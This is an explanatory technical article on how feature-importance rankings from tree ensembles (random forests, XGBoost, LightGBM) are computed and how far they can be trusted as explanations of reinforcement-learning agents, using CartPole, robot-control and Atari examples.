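# Feature-importance rankings from tree ensembles as explanations of agent behaviour, and their stability under retraining

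## What does it mean to explain an agent by ranking its input variables?

A feature-importance ranking lists the input variables of a statistical model in order of how much each one contributed to the model's fit. Software for training tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) produces such a ranking automatically, usually as a bar chart. Some agents (programs that choose a series of actions to pursue a goal) use a tree ensemble to make those choices. Researchers study other agents by fitting a tree ensemble to their recorded actions. In both cases, readers may be tempted to treat the top-ranked variable as what drives the agent.

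Ranking an agent's input variables is a form of what *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls feature-level explanation, which identifies the most important features in what an agent observes. Other methods in the survey identify the critical moments in a run or the training data that most shaped the agent.

### CartPole

CartPole is a common first task in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In this simulation, a cart runs on a frictionless track with a pole hinged to it, and the agent has to keep the pole upright. It has two actions, pushing the cart left or right, and earns a reward of +1 for every step. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a manual page for a software library that supplies the simulation, the agent observes a state made up of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity (how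 fast it is tipping). An episode, or one attempt, begins with all four close to zero and ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version).

In the loop described in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the agent observes a state and acts, and the simulation returns a new state and a reward, repeating until the episode ends. The agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes is its policy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each state to a set of probabilities over the actions, so in some state a policy might push left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward. For hard problems, the policy is commonly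 a neural network with thousands of parameters, and nobody can read a rule off them.

### Trees and ensembles of trees

A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each of which compares one input variable with a threshold. The result determines which test comes next, and the path ends in a leaf that holds the answer, which for an agent is an action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a tree with four leaves is enough for near-optimal play in CartPole. They describe one such tree in rules that anyone can check by hand: if the pole leans left and is turning left, push left; if it leans right and is turning right, push right; if it leans one way and is turning the other, push towards the side it leans towards.

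Training software builds a tree from a table of examples, where each row might hold a state and the action taken in it. It tries many splits of the table, keeps the one that best separates the actions (or, if the actions are numbers, gives the smallest prediction error), then repeats this within each part.

*Introduction to Boosted Trees*, from the manual of the tree-ensemble program XGBoost, explains that a single tree is usually too weak for practical use. A random forest grows many trees independently and averages their predictions. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose the recorded push has a strength of 1.0 and the trees so far predict 0.6. If the loss is squared error, the next tree is fitted to the remaining 0.4. The ensemble then adds only a fraction of that tree's prediction, a precaution that *Local Updates, Global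 Learning (LUGL)* (2026) calls shrinkage. Random forests and boosted ensembles have the same form once trained, but they are trained differently.

The ensemble is more accurate than a single tree, but it is too large for people to read. *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression* (Koirala and Fleming, 2024) typically uses 100 trees with a depth of 11 for one of its methods on simulated walking robots. A tree of that depth can have 2,048 leaves, so the ensemble can have more than 200,000, compared with four in the CartPole tree. The ranking summarises the ensemble with one number per variable. For every split, the software records how much the split improved the fit and credits that improvement to the variable it split on. It then adds up each variable's credits over all the trees.

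### Whose ranking is it?

In the simplest case the ensemble is the policy, so a ranking describes the model that picks the actions. Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*, trained forests and boosted trees to play CartPole directly. Their models receive the state and a command, which specifies how much reward to collect and in how many steps. From past episodes, they learn which action went with each combination of state and command. The command is therefore an input variable too, although it doesn't describe the cart or the pole. On the 200-step version, the random forest averaged 188 steps and XGBoost 199, about the same as a neural network.

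Even then, the ensemble may be fitted to more than the agent's actions. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2024) grow a boosted ensemble while the agent acts. They run the current policy, compute how its outputs should shift to bring more reward, fit the next tree to that shift, and repeat. Each leaf holds both the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward, so both share the same splits. Part of a variable's importance may therefore come from splits that mainly improved the reward estimate, and a ranking over the shared trees would not separate that part from the variable's importance for choosing actions.

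The ensemble can also be a surrogate model, fitted to imitate another policy so that people can inspect the surrogate instead. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020) uses single trees, random forests or boosted trees to imitate a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Any ranking then comes from the surrogate. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, is unusually careful on this point. It treats the importances as explaining the random forest, not the language model that the forest imitates, and interprets them only after comparing the forest's fidelity with that of other surrogates.

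Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's actions match those of the original, and a good score in the game is poor evidence of it. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore reports the match between the two policies separately from their performance. In a comparison by Vos and Verwer, for example, VIPER, a method that copies a neural network into a single tree, produced trees that averaged 367 steps on CartPole, while the original networks averaged 306. The standard errors exceed 100 for both, so the trees may not really be better, but clearly nobody could infer from these scores that a tree and its network push the cart the same way in the same states.

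*ReShap* (2026) fits its surrogates to the states that the agent visits, so they are a reasonable guide to those states but untested elsewhere. A surrogate can also match an agent's actions closely while using the variables differently. In *CDT* (2020), trees that agreed with a known agent on up to 97.5% of its actions gave importances that differed from the agent's own.

When an ensemble is fitted to a log of actions, the data may not come from a single policy. Some of the recordings used by Koirala and Fleming contain the runs of one skilled controller or one mediocre controller, some combine the two, and some contain the runs of a controller whose policy kept changing because it was still learning. If half of a CartPole log came from an agent that reacts only to the pole and half from an agent that reacts only to the cart, an ensemble fitted to the whole log would give credit to variables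 of both kinds, and the chart would describe an agent that never existed. If the source of a log is unknown, one cannot tell whether this has happened.

Koirala and Fleming then use their ensembles to control the robots, so the same feature-importance chart could be read as describing either the new tree policy or the controllers that produced the recordings. It describes the tree policy directly, but applying it to the original controllers requires an inference. That inference is less direct for one of their two methods, which gives more weight to recorded actions that were followed by high reward. The weighting is meant to make the ensemble perform better than the recorded behaviour, and to the extent that it does, the ensemble acts differently from the original controllers.

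### Four questions behind one chart

Someone who looks at a bar chart of importances may want to know any of the following:

1. Which variables did the fitted model use to reduce its training error?
2. Which variables change the model's output?
3. Which variables change the agent's action?
4. Which variables matter for the agent's success?

The ranking directly measures only how much the software reduced training error by using each variable as it built the trees. Calculating it doesn't involve changing an input and observing the output, comparing the agent's actions, or running an episode. Conclusions about output, action or success are further inferences, and each can be wrong.

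A variable can have high credit but little effect on the output, because credit is only ever added. If a later boosted tree largely cancels the effect of an earlier one, the splits in both trees still count towards the variable's credit, although the output hardly depends on it any more. Even when the ensemble is the policy, a variable can change the output considerably without ever changing the action. An agent that always takes the more probable action will push left whether the model gives that push a probability of 0.9 or 0.6. The gap between output and action is wider when the ensemble is a surrogate, because the output comes from the surrogate and the action from the agent it approximates.

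Importance scores are an even weaker guide to which variables determine success. In CartPole, a wrong push while the pole is nearly upright does no harm if the next pushes correct it, but near the end of the track one wrong push can end the episode. A policy might use the cart's position only there. Those states would fill few rows of the training table, so splits on position would receive little importance even if position decided whether the agent survives. The four-leaf tree, as Vos and Verwer describe it, does not use the cart's position, so position has zero importance in that tree, yet the episode still ends if the cart drifts too far.

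Beechey and colleagues make a related distinction for reinforcement learning in general. They separate explanations of behaviour (why the agent took this action), outcomes (what the action leads to) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes). In their view, earlier work with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a result among its contributors, often conflated these and never explained outcomes. Their behaviour and outcomes correspond to action and success in the list above. The list also includes training error and model output because the tree ensemble's own fit has to be explained too.

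If no split in the ensemble uses a variable, it follows without further testing that the variable cannot change the model's output. If the ensemble is the whole policy, the variable cannot directly change the agent's action either. In this respect, an importance of zero is more informative than a high one. But if the ensemble is only a copy of the agent, the agent itself may still use the variable.

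### One number per variable

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reports a common distinction between global explanations, which describe a whole policy, and local ones, which explain the choice of one action. The standard ranking is global. It is the same for every state, so it cannot explain why the agent pushed left at step 212, and the top-ranked variable may have had no part in that choice. Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues present impurity importance as a tool for global explanation, but they also plot scores that change during an episode. These scores need an extra computation, for instance one that counts only the splits a given state passes through, and readers need to know which kind of score a chart shows.

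A ranking also doesn't show which action a variable's values favour. If we swap left and right in the action labels used to train a CartPole tree and then retrain it, the new tree has the same splits, and each split separates the actions equally well. The two rankings are therefore identical, even though one agent balances the pole and the other knocks it over.

A ranking also omits the thresholds and how the variables work together. In a harder version of the task, where the pole starts out hanging down, Vos and Verwer obtained a tree whose first tests divide the track at cart positions −0.897 and 0.912. Outside those limits, the agent mostly drives back towards the centre, except when the cart and pole are both moving outwards and the pole already leans far over. Between them, it controls the pole. The importance score for cart position includes neither the two limits nor the exception.

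The four-leaf tree is a clearer example. All its rules amount to pushing towards the side on which the pole leans, and the direction of turning seems redundant. If the tests on turning do anything, they shift the exact angle at which the tree switches from one push to the other. A ranking would assign angular velocity some share of the fit but leave out that angle, which is the only thing the variable affects.

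## How are gain and impurity importances computed?

The two scores differ in how they measure the improvement in fit from a split. Impurity importance, the usual score for random forests, measures fit by how mixed the actions are in each group of rows. Gain importance, its counterpart for boosted trees, uses the loss that the software minimises during training. The two formulas are similar, and larger differences arise when the software combines the improvements from many splits into one number per variable.

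### Impurity importance

Each test in a tree applies to the training rows that reach its node. If the actions are discrete, such as left and right, the software usually uses the Gini impurity to measure how mixed they are at that node. This is 1 minus the sum of the squared proportions of the actions. Suppose 100 rows reach a node, 60 with a push to the left and 40 with a push to the right. The impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. A test on pole angle sends 50 rows each way. One group has 45 left pushes and 5 right pushes, for an impurity of 0.18. The other has 15 and 35, for an impurity of 0.42. The average is 0.30, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.18. If the groups differ in size, the average is weighted by their size.

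If the action is a number, such as a torque, the variance of the actions at the node replaces the Gini impurity. With two actions, the two measures differ only by a constant factor. If we code a left push as 0 and a right push as 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right pushes, and the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, point out that the equivalence also holds for more than two actions if each action has its own column of zeros and ones.

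The software then weights each reduction by the share of the training rows that reach the node. If the 100 rows above belong to a table of 400, the split on pole angle earns 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045. The importance of variable k in one tree is the sum of these credits:

I(k) = Σ (N(t) / n) × Δ(t)

The sum runs over every node t that tests variable k. N(t) is the number of rows reaching the node, n is the number of rows used to train the tree, and Δ(t) is the fall in impurity. For a forest, the software averages I(k) over the trees. A random forest considers only a random subset of the variables at each node, so a variable's importance can increase at a node where a better variable wasn't available.

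Most software finally divides each score by the total over all variables, so that the scores add up to 1. Without this step, the scores in a tree add up to the impurity at the root minus the impurity that remains in the leaves, which is the amount of variation in the actions that the tree accounts for. The divided scores add up to 1 whether the forest accounts for 10% of the variation or 95%, so they do not show how well it fits.

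Li and colleagues credit the single-tree version to Leo Breiman and his co-authors, who published *Classification and Regression Trees* in 1984. Breiman's random forests, introduced in 2001, made it possible to average the measure over many trees. In the same year, Jerome Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* extended it to boosted trees as relative influence, which is the total reduction in squared error from a variable's splits, averaged over all the trees.

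### XGBoost's gain

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, derive a split score for boosting that works for any loss with a first and second derivative, not just squared error.

If the new tree adds w to a row's current prediction ŷ, the loss for that row changes by approximately gw + ½hw², where g is the slope of the loss at ŷ (the first derivative) and h is the rate at which that slope changes (the second derivative). For the squared-error loss ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the recorded action, g is the current error ŷ − y and h is 1 for every row.

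All the rows in a leaf receive the same w. Let G be the sum of g over those rows and H the sum of h. Chen and Guestrin add two penalties on complicated trees: ½λw², which keeps the added amounts small, and a fixed charge γ for each leaf. The leaf then contributes

Gw + ½(H + λ)w² + γ

to the objective. This is a parabola in w. Its lowest point is at w = −G/(H + λ), where its value is −½G²/(H + λ) + γ.

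A split replaces one leaf with two. If the sums are G₁ and H₁ for the left group and G₂ and H₂ for the right group, the gain is the value of the old leaf minus the values of the two new ones:

gain = ½ [ G₁²/(H₁ + λ) + G₂²/(H₂ + λ) − (G₁ + G₂)²/(H₁ + H₂ + λ) ] − γ

The γ remains because the split adds one leaf to the tree. If the current prediction is too high for half the rows and too low for the other half, their errors cancel and G is near zero. A split that separates the two halves produces two large sums of opposite sign, and because the sums are squared, both increase the gain.

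With squared error and no penalties, H is the number of rows, and the bracket is exactly the fall in squared error. For other losses, *pGMM Kernel Regression and Comparisons with Boosted Trees* (2022) derives the unpenalised bracket as the fall in a weighted squared error, where each row has weight h and target −g/h. Gain is therefore also an impurity reduction, computed on the error left when the tree is built. When boosted trees predict left or right, h is p(1 − p), where p is the current predicted probability of a right push. A row at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and a row at p = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, so rows that the ensemble already predicts correctly and confidently add little to the importances from later trees.

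Chen and Guestrin's pseudocode for finding the best split omits the ½ and the γ from the gain formula, while *ZKBoost* (2026), a method for proving that someone trained an XGBoost model correctly, includes both. The ½ doesn't affect the variables' shares, but subtracting γ does, because it removes a larger fraction of a small gain than of a large one.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent observes two variables, angle and velocity, each either −1 or +1. A log contains 100 rows, 25 for each of the four combinations. The agent's action is 2 × angle + velocity, so it is 3, 1, −1 or −3. The average action is zero, and a model that always predicts zero has a total squared error of 25 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 500.

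A split on angle puts the actions 3 and 1 in one group, with a mean of 2, and −1 and −3 in the other, with a mean of −2. Every action is now 1 away from its group's mean, so the squared error has fallen by 400, to 100. Splitting on velocity first would have cut it by only 100, so the software chooses angle. It then splits each group on velocity, which separates 3 from 1 and −1 from −3. Each of these splits removes 50 of the remaining error, leaving none.

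XGBoost's formula gives the same figures. With a starting prediction of zero, the rows with positive angle have G = −100 and H = 50, and the rest have G = 100 and H = 50. If λ and γ are zero, the bracket for the first split is 200 + 200 − 0 = 400. Splitting the positive-angle group on velocity gives two groups of 25 rows, one with G = −75 and the other with G = −25, so the bracket is 225 + 25 − 200 = 50.

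The finished tree fits the log perfectly, and its features can be scored in several ways. Total gain gives angle 400 and velocity 100, or 80% and 20%. Average gain per split gives angle 400 and velocity 50, or 89% and 11%. The number of splits gives angle one and velocity two, or 33% and 67%, which ranks velocity first. Velocity has the higher count only because the tree tests it separately on each side of the first split.

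Li and colleagues prove that a variable's impurity importance is the average, over the training rows, of its contribution to the prediction multiplied by the true action. In this tree the contributions are 2 × angle and 1 × velocity, and the averages are 4 and 1, which gives the 80:20 split. Angle moves the action only twice as far as velocity does, but its importance is four times as large because the score is in squared units.

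The result also depends on how the log records the action. If the log contained only the action's sign, angle alone would determine the recorded value. The first split would reduce the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0, leaving nothing for further splits to reduce. Angle would then receive 100% of the importance and the other feature 0%, even though the agent is the same.

The penalties also affect the importances. λ has more effect on small groups, which lie lower in the tree, where this tree splits on velocity. Angle's share of the total gain (before subtracting γ) rises from 80% with λ = 0 to about 82% with λ = 1 and 93% with λ = 10. With λ = 20, neither split on velocity has a positive gain, so the tree no longer uses velocity. Without penalties, adding more trees does not change the shares in this example. If each tree corrects only 30% of the remaining error, the second tree has the same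 splits as the first, and all three gains fall to 49% of their original size.

### What the software returns

XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five importance types for trees. Besides the three scores above, there are two based on cover, which is the amount of data that reaches a variable's splits. LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, offers two types. On the example tree, with no penalties, the options give these results:

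| Score | Angle | Velocity | Shares | Name of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 400 | 100 | 80:20 | "total_gain" in XGBoost, "gain" in LightGBM |
| Average gain per split | 400 | 50 | 89:11 | "gain" in XGBoost |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 33:67 | "weight" in XGBoost, "split" in LightGBM |
| Average cover per split | 100 | 50 | 67:33 | "cover" in XGBoost |
| Total cover | 100 | 100 | 50:50 | "total_cover" in XGBoost |

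Another useful split on a feature raises its total but can lower its average. If the tree had a second split on angle that cut the error by 10, angle's total would rise to 410, but its average would fall to 205.

XGBoost's basic Python function for importances, get_score, counts splits by default, so it would rank velocity first in the example. It also omits variables that no split uses, so they are missing from any chart drawn from its output. LightGBM's plotting function also counts splits unless the model's settings specify otherwise. Scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, returns the normalised total reduction in impurity for its trees and forests, which is 80% to 20% in the example.

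Two charts labelled "gain" may show different quantities. In XGBoost's Python function, gain is an average, but *Feature importance*, XGBoost's manual page for R users, describes the "Gain" column as each variable's share of the total. Two people could fit the same tree and both report "gain", with one giving angle 89% and the other 80%. ELI5, a separate tool for inspecting models, uses gain by default for LightGBM and describes it as an average, whereas LightGBM's documentation describes a total.

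The same line of code can return a different kind of importance after XGBoost is updated. XGBoost also has an interface modelled on scikit-learn's, which stores the importances in an attribute called feature_importances_. According to an answer to *What is the feature importance method for the Sklearn XGBoost?* on XGBoost's user forum, the attribute holds split counts divided by their total. In what appears to be a later release, XGBoost's source code sets the default to average gain. The Python reference lists the available types for this attribute without naming a default. On the example tree, updating from the first version to the second would have raised angle's importance from 33% to 89% and reversed the ranking.

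In a chart labelled only "feature importance", a tall bar might mean that the variable was used in one very valuable split or in hundreds of nearly worthless ones. Koirala and Fleming present feature-importance rankings as evidence that their robot policies are explainable, but the text of their paper doesn't name the importance type. To reproduce a chart, a reader would need the importance type, the software version, the penalties, and the number and depth of the trees.

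They would also need any weights on the rows, because a row with a weight of 0.25 counts as a quarter of a row in both G and H. In the method that favours well-rewarded actions, Koirala and Fleming score the future reward after each action from 0 to 1 and raise that score to a power p to get the row's weight. A row with a score of 0.5 counts half as much as the best row if p is 1, but an eighth as much if p is 3. The importances can therefore change with p on the same log.

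### Actions with several dimensions

A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as one torque for each joint. One task in Koirala and Fleming's paper uses a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. Drawing a chart with a single bar per input variable requires combining the importances for all these outputs, and Koirala and Fleming don't explain how they do so.

XGBoost can train a model with several outputs in two ways. It can build separate trees for each output, or shared trees in which each leaf holds one number per output. The version 3.3.0 announcement describes shared trees as still under active development (XGBoost, 2026). For models with several outputs, the XGBoost reference describes feature_importances_ as "averaged" over the outputs, and puts the word in quotation marks because the operation depends on the importance type. For total gain, the operation is a sum over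 every split in every tree.

A plain sum gives more influence to outputs with larger numbers. For instance, the example agent could have a second action, angle + 2 × velocity, with a separate tree fitted to it. This tree is the mirror image of the first, with a gain of 400 for velocity and 100 for angle, so each variable totals 500 over both trees. If we record the second action in a unit ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and its squared errors 100 times larger. Angle's total becomes 400 + 10,000 = 10,400, and velocity's becomes 100 + 40,000 = 40,100. Velocity now has 79% of the importance, although the agent behaves exactly as before. If we had made the unit ten times larger instead, angle would have had 79%.

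In the example, split counts do not depend on the unit, and each variable always has three. They can change with the unit if γ is above zero, because gains grow or shrink with the unit but γ does not. An output with small values may then lose splits it would have kept in another unit.

In shared trees, an action's unit can also affect the tree's structure. Suppose a split's score is the sum of its gains for the two actions, and angle and velocity tie for the first split when both actions use the same unit. If a change of unit makes the second action's values ten times larger, velocity scores much higher, and all later splits depend on that choice. The tree then predicts the first action using splits chosen mainly for the second.

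The problem remains even when every joint uses the same unit, because a joint that swings through its full range produces more variance than one the policy barely moves, and so dominates the sum. One remedy is to divide each output by its standard deviation before training. Another is to convert the importances to percentages separately for each output and then average them. In the example this gives 80:20 and 20:80, which average to 50:50 whatever the units. But both remedies weight every joint equally, including one that hardly affects how the robot moves.

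When each output has its own trees, the outputs don't need to be combined. XGBoost's R function accepts a list of the trees to include, and the manual uses this to rank features separately for each class of a classifier. If the trees for different joints can be identified in the same way, a researcher can draw one chart per joint. For the two-action agent, those charts would show that angle matters most for the first action and velocity for the second, a difference that is not visible in the combined 50:50 chart.

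## What have these rankings said about particular agents?

Two research groups have ranked the input variables of tree ensembles that play CartPole. Koirala and Fleming found that the pole's angle and angular velocity matter more than the cart's position and velocity. Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues also ranked the pole's angular velocity first, but in their forest the cart's position scores high at the start of an episode. The two groups used different data, inputs and kinds of score, so their rankings are hard to compare directly.

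### Boosted trees trained on recorded behaviour

Koirala and Fleming work on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try out actions. They treat this as a regression problem in which a model predicts the recorded action from the recorded state. A model that only imitated the log would reproduce its mistakes along with its good moves, so they also use the recorded rewards in one of two ways.

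Their return-weighted method trains XGBoost to minimise

J = Σ (aₙ − π(sₙ))² × R̃ₙᵖ

Here sₙ is a recorded state, aₙ is the action taken in it and π(sₙ) is the ensemble's action. R̃ₙᵖ is the row weight introduced earlier, where R̃ₙ is the sum of future rewards (with later ones discounted), rescaled so that the lowest sum in the log becomes 0 and the highest 1. If p is 0, every row counts equally and the method is plain imitation.

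Their return-conditioned method leaves the rows unweighted and makes the reward an input:

J = Σ (aₙ − π(sₙ, Rₙ, tₙ))²

Rₙ is the return-to-go, the undiscounted reward that the recorded agent went on to collect, and tₙ is the time step. Future reward is unknown when the policy is in use, so the user sets a target for the episode's total reward and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. A ranking for this policy covers the return-to-go and the time step as well as the state.

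On the simulated walking robots, the return-conditioned method typically uses 1,000 trees of depth 6, and the return-weighted method 100 trees of depth 11. Koirala and Fleming recommend these settings as starting points for most tasks, but reduce the 100 trees to 50 for the robot hand, which has smaller datasets. They don't give the settings for their two simple tasks, CartPole and Pendulum.

For CartPole, Koirala and Fleming used a log of medium-quality play, and both methods reached expert-level returns after less than a second of training. In the importance chart, which is for the return-weighted policy, the two pole variables rank above the two cart variables. The paper also prints one tree from an ensemble, which mostly pushes left if the pole's angle is negative and right if it is positive. Another plot shows the policy's choice for each combination of pole angle and pole velocity,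 including the direction of the push, which a ranking omits. However, the plot covers only a stationary cart at the centre of the track, where its position is least likely to matter.

The training objective may itself have lowered the importance of the cart's position. Every step in CartPole earns a reward of 1, so a row's future reward depends only on how many steps were left in its episode. The last step of any episode has the lowest possible future reward, which becomes a weight of 0. With 200-step episodes, no discounting and p = 1, a row ten steps before the end has a weight of about 0.05. The steps just before a cart runs off the track therefore have almost no weight, although the cart's position matters most then. Koirala and Fleming conclude that the pole variables are more critical for stabilising the pole. That may well be true, but the ranking does not measure how much each variable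 contributes to success.

In Pendulum, the agent applies a torque to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. It observes the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity. The cosine and sine had equal importance scores, and the angular velocity's score was also substantial. These scores rule out a policy that ignores one of its inputs, but they show little else about how the agent chooses its torque, and the angle's importance is split between two variables.

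### Forests that follow a command

Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues trained their models while the agents played, and the agents took one action in five at random to explore. They trained each type of model five times, with different random seeds, for 500 episodes per run, using their software's default settings. They tested the trained models over 100 runs. Besides CartPole, they used Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link arm and loses a point for every step it takes, and Lunar Lander, in which it fires engines to land a spacecraft. For each task they ranked the variables of one ensemble, either a random forest or extremely randomised trees. The latter is a similar method that picks its thresholds partly at random.

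| Task | Ensemble ranked | Its mean reward | Neural network's mean reward | Most important variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Random forest | 188 ± 14 | 200 ± 0.3 | Pole's angular velocity |
| Acrobot | Extremely randomised trees | −100 ± 94 | −75 ± 15 | Angular velocities of both links |
| Lunar Lander | Random forest | −55 ± 96 | −157 ± 71 | Height |

Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues find the Lunar Lander result intuitive because the craft approaches the surface from above. But a successful landing earns +100 and a crash −100, so a forest that averages −55 probably crashed often, even though it did better than the other five model types. Its ranking shows how a rather poor agent chose its engines. A good agent might depend much more on speed and tilt, but a reader using the chart to learn how to land could not tell whether it does.

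Some importance scores varied with the agent's state. In CartPole, the pole's angular velocity scored even higher when the pole was out of balance, and the cart's position scored high only at the start. In Lunar Lander, the craft's angle, angular velocity and vertical speed scored low far from the ground and higher just before landing, while the leg-contact sensors scored low throughout. Standard impurity importance cannot show such differences because it gives each feature the same score in every state.

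The paper only partly explains the method used instead. It describes the scores as mean decreases in impurity, following earlier work by Louppe and colleagues, computed for individual states while the trained model was playing, but it gives no formula. Even if the scores count only the splits that a state passes through, several formulas are possible. In the earlier example tree, which predicts 2 × angle + velocity, a state where both variables are 1 passes one split on angle, with a gain of 400, and one on velocity, with a gain of 50, so angle has 89% of the gain along the path. If we instead measure how far each split moves the prediction, angle's share is 67%, because the split on angle moves it from 0 to 2 and the split on velocity moves it from 2 to 3.

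The formula affects how we should read the high score for the cart's position at the start of an episode. All four variables are close to zero then, so a high score for position is odd. If the score is based on the gains along the path, a split on position would raise it even if the cart were nowhere near the threshold. The high score would then mean only that the forest often splits on position, not that the position at that moment affected the push.

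The paper also doesn't say which of the five trained forests it ranks, and it discusses only the state variables, although the two numbers in the command are inputs too. In CartPole, both numbers start at 200 and fall by 1 at each step, so they are always equal. Without their importance scores, we can't tell how much of the forest's fit came from the state.

A local score, which explains one action at one moment, is easier to interpret if the researchers define it. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model answers questions about a trained controller. In one example, the controller regulates the water levels in four connected tanks, and a user asks which variable contributed most to its decision at time 4,020. The answer is the error in the level of tank 2, which contributed +5.8 to one of the two control actions. This score is a SHAP value, a variable's share of one prediction, computed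 by averaging over the orders in which the variables could be revealed. Its sign shows the direction of the effect.

### INTERPRETER and the missing divers

A ranking can also draw attention to something an agent does not do. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which copies a neural network into one small decision tree and converts the tree into a short Python program. The method produces a single tree rather than an ensemble, but the tree's feature importances raise the same questions.

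INTERPRETER first removes variables that never change. It then lets the current tree play, labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. It usually does this ten times, with 10,000 steps each time, and keeps the tree that plays best. In Atari games, the inputs are the positions of objects on the screen, and each test in the tree uses either one variable or the difference between two.

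Kohler and colleagues computed feature importances for trees of 16 nodes. In Pong, the most important feature is the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, it is the chicken's vertical speed. A human player would expect both results. However, the most important features do not include the divers in Seaquest, a submarine game whose manual tells players to rescue them, or the joey in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to reach her joey.

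To check this, Kohler and colleagues watched both the original networks and the trees play. The Seaquest agent fought sharks and the Kangaroo agent fought monkeys. Both games reward fighting, so the agents had learned to collect points rather than follow the manual. The researchers don't report how many episodes they watched, but they measured diver rescues in another Seaquest experiment. The original 32-node program saved at least one diver in 18.6% of cases. When they added a rule at the top that sends the submarine up if a diver is present, the figure rose to 98.5%.

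The rankings alone would not have established that the agents ignored these goals, whereas watching the agents play does. The 32-node Seaquest program compares a diver's height with a shark's in two tests, but it uses these tests to choose how to move and fire. In Kangaroo, INTERPRETER removes the ladders from the inputs because they never move, so their importance is zero even if the agent spends the whole game climbing them. The joey's importance would also be zero if it stayed in one place, because a tree cannot use a variable that never changes to separate actions. An agent can still head for a fixed target without an input that gives the target's position.

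A sensible variable at the top of the ranking can also distract from a problem lower down. One of the six tests in Kohler and colleagues' Pong program uses the opponent's vertical position. This does no harm during training, when the opponent's position and the ball's are 99.9% correlated. But if the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, policies that depend on its position can fail. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in that test, the program played equally well in the normal game and no longer got worse in the modified one. A reader who saw only that the distance to the ball ranked first would have had no reason to look for the problem.

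For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, INTERPRETER's tree relies mainly on the height of the torso, which Kohler and colleagues list among the clear cases. Koirala and Fleming's ensembles for the same robot rank the velocity and angle of the foot joint first. The rankings may differ because INTERPRETER's trees, unlike the agent they copy, fail to control Hopper, as Kohler and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper.

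### How well do surrogates match their agents?

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, trained a neural network agent on each of 13 games and fitted a decision tree to its actions. The agent takes pixels as input, while the tree takes the position and velocity of each sprite (a connected patch of one colour, such as the ball or the paddle).

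Fidelity was the share of recorded steps, held out from training, on which the tree chose the agent's action. Without added randomness, it ranged from 74% in Boxing to 99% in Kung Fu Master. With "sticky" actions, where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time so that the agents end up in more varied situations, fidelity fell in 12 of the 13 games. In Seaquest it fell from 93% to 66%, although the task was the same.

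On complete episodes kept out of training, without sticky actions, the trees matched at least 90% of the agent's actions in 11 games, but only 68% in Demon Attack and 58% in Boxing. These episodes differed from the training ones only in how many steps the agent waited at the start, 25 to 29 instead of 0 to 24. This makes them a fairly easy test, and the results are weak evidence of how the trees would do in situations unlike those in the log.

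Sieusahai and Guzdial recognised that a tree could choose the right action for the wrong reason. For a further test they replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 boosted trees and used SHAP values to find the sprites that mattered most to it. They then swapped the values for those sprites with values from other recorded states, picking the swap that most reduced the ensemble's support for its original action. Finally they showed the altered state to the agent. If it relied on the same sprites, its action should often change too. Results for six of the games show that this does not go hand in hand with fidelity:

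| Game | Tree matches agent | Tree matches agent, sticky actions | Agent's action changes after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 99% | 88% | 74% |
| Asterix | 96% | 91% | 41% |
| Gopher | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Seaquest | 93% | 66% | 77% |
| Breakout | 92% | 86% | 93% |
| Boxing | 74% | 78% | 86% |

Across all 13 games, changing the sprites that mattered most to the surrogate changed the agent's action 72% of the time. Sieusahai and Guzdial take this as strong evidence that the agent and surrogate decide in similar ways. The evidence is weaker than that because they do not report what happens when the unimportant sprites change instead, and an agent that reacts to almost any change would also score highly. The low figures are more informative. In Asterix, the surrogate tree matched 96% of the agent's actions, yet changing the tree's most important sprites changed the agent's action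 less than half the time.

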